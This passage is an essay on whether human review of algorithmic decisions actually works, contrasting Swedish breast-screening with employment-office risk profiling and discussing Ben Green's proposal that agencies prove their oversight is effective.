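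A radiologist and the AI also look at the same image, which contains nearly everything that matters. But the facts that would correct a job seeker's category are often known only to the job seeker, so the adviser has to ask for them. If a low-risk score is accurate, a radiologist can safely spend less time on the scan. If an adviser spends less time with a low-risk job seeker, their conversation is shorter and the missing facts are less likely to come up.

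Finally, a needless call-back causes worry and some further tests, after which doctors correct the mistake. No comparable check follows when an employment office wrongly classes someone as too far from the labour market. An employment service could copy this follow-up more easily than the rest of the Swedish design, by using a low score to prompt a longer interview rather than to withhold a course.

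### Should agencies have to prove that review works?

Swedish researchers tested their procedure on more than 100,000 women before recommending it, but most agencies that rely on human review have not tested theirs. Ben Green surveyed oversight policies and found that they mostly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He wants to reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency could adopt the system.

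The argument is that the agency, unlike a caseworker, can change the caseload, the software and the targets. But if a human signature is enough to make a doubtful algorithm acceptable, the agency has little reason to find out whether the review works. Requiring evidence of that first would give the agency a reason to check.

An agency would have to decide what counts as working. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than people alone. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, doctors with the AI scored 81% against the AI's 90%, so they fell short of the first standard. In the other three blocks they met the first standard by beating the AI, but fell short of the second because they did worse than they had unaided. An agency could have claimed success or failure in any of those three blocks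 by choosing its standard after seeing the results.

The main objection is that a test of accuracy leaves out much of a reviewer's purpose. A person can show mercy, make an exception that the rules don't provide for, or listen to someone who thinks the system made a mistake. If the Polish ministry had removed the counsellors' power to change profiles because they rarely used it, job seekers would have lost the few corrections that counsellors did make.

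Under Green's rule, an agency that can't show that review works could keep its staff and drop the algorithm. But an agency that bought the algorithm to save money may prefer to drop the staff. Where the law allows fully automated decisions, it could cite the failed test of human review as a reason to adopt them. A stricter version of the rule would require the agency to show, before it removes a reviewer, that people can still reach someone with the time and authority to change the result.

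The objection is also weaker than it looks when reviewers have little time. A counsellor with four minutes per interview has little opportunity to show mercy or hear an appeal, so keeping her signature on the form preserves very little discretion. An agency could test whether she has any fairly cheaply, by having actors or volunteers attend practice interviews, each with a relevant fact missing from the file, such as a promise of work in the spring. It could then count how often the fact comes up and changes the decision.
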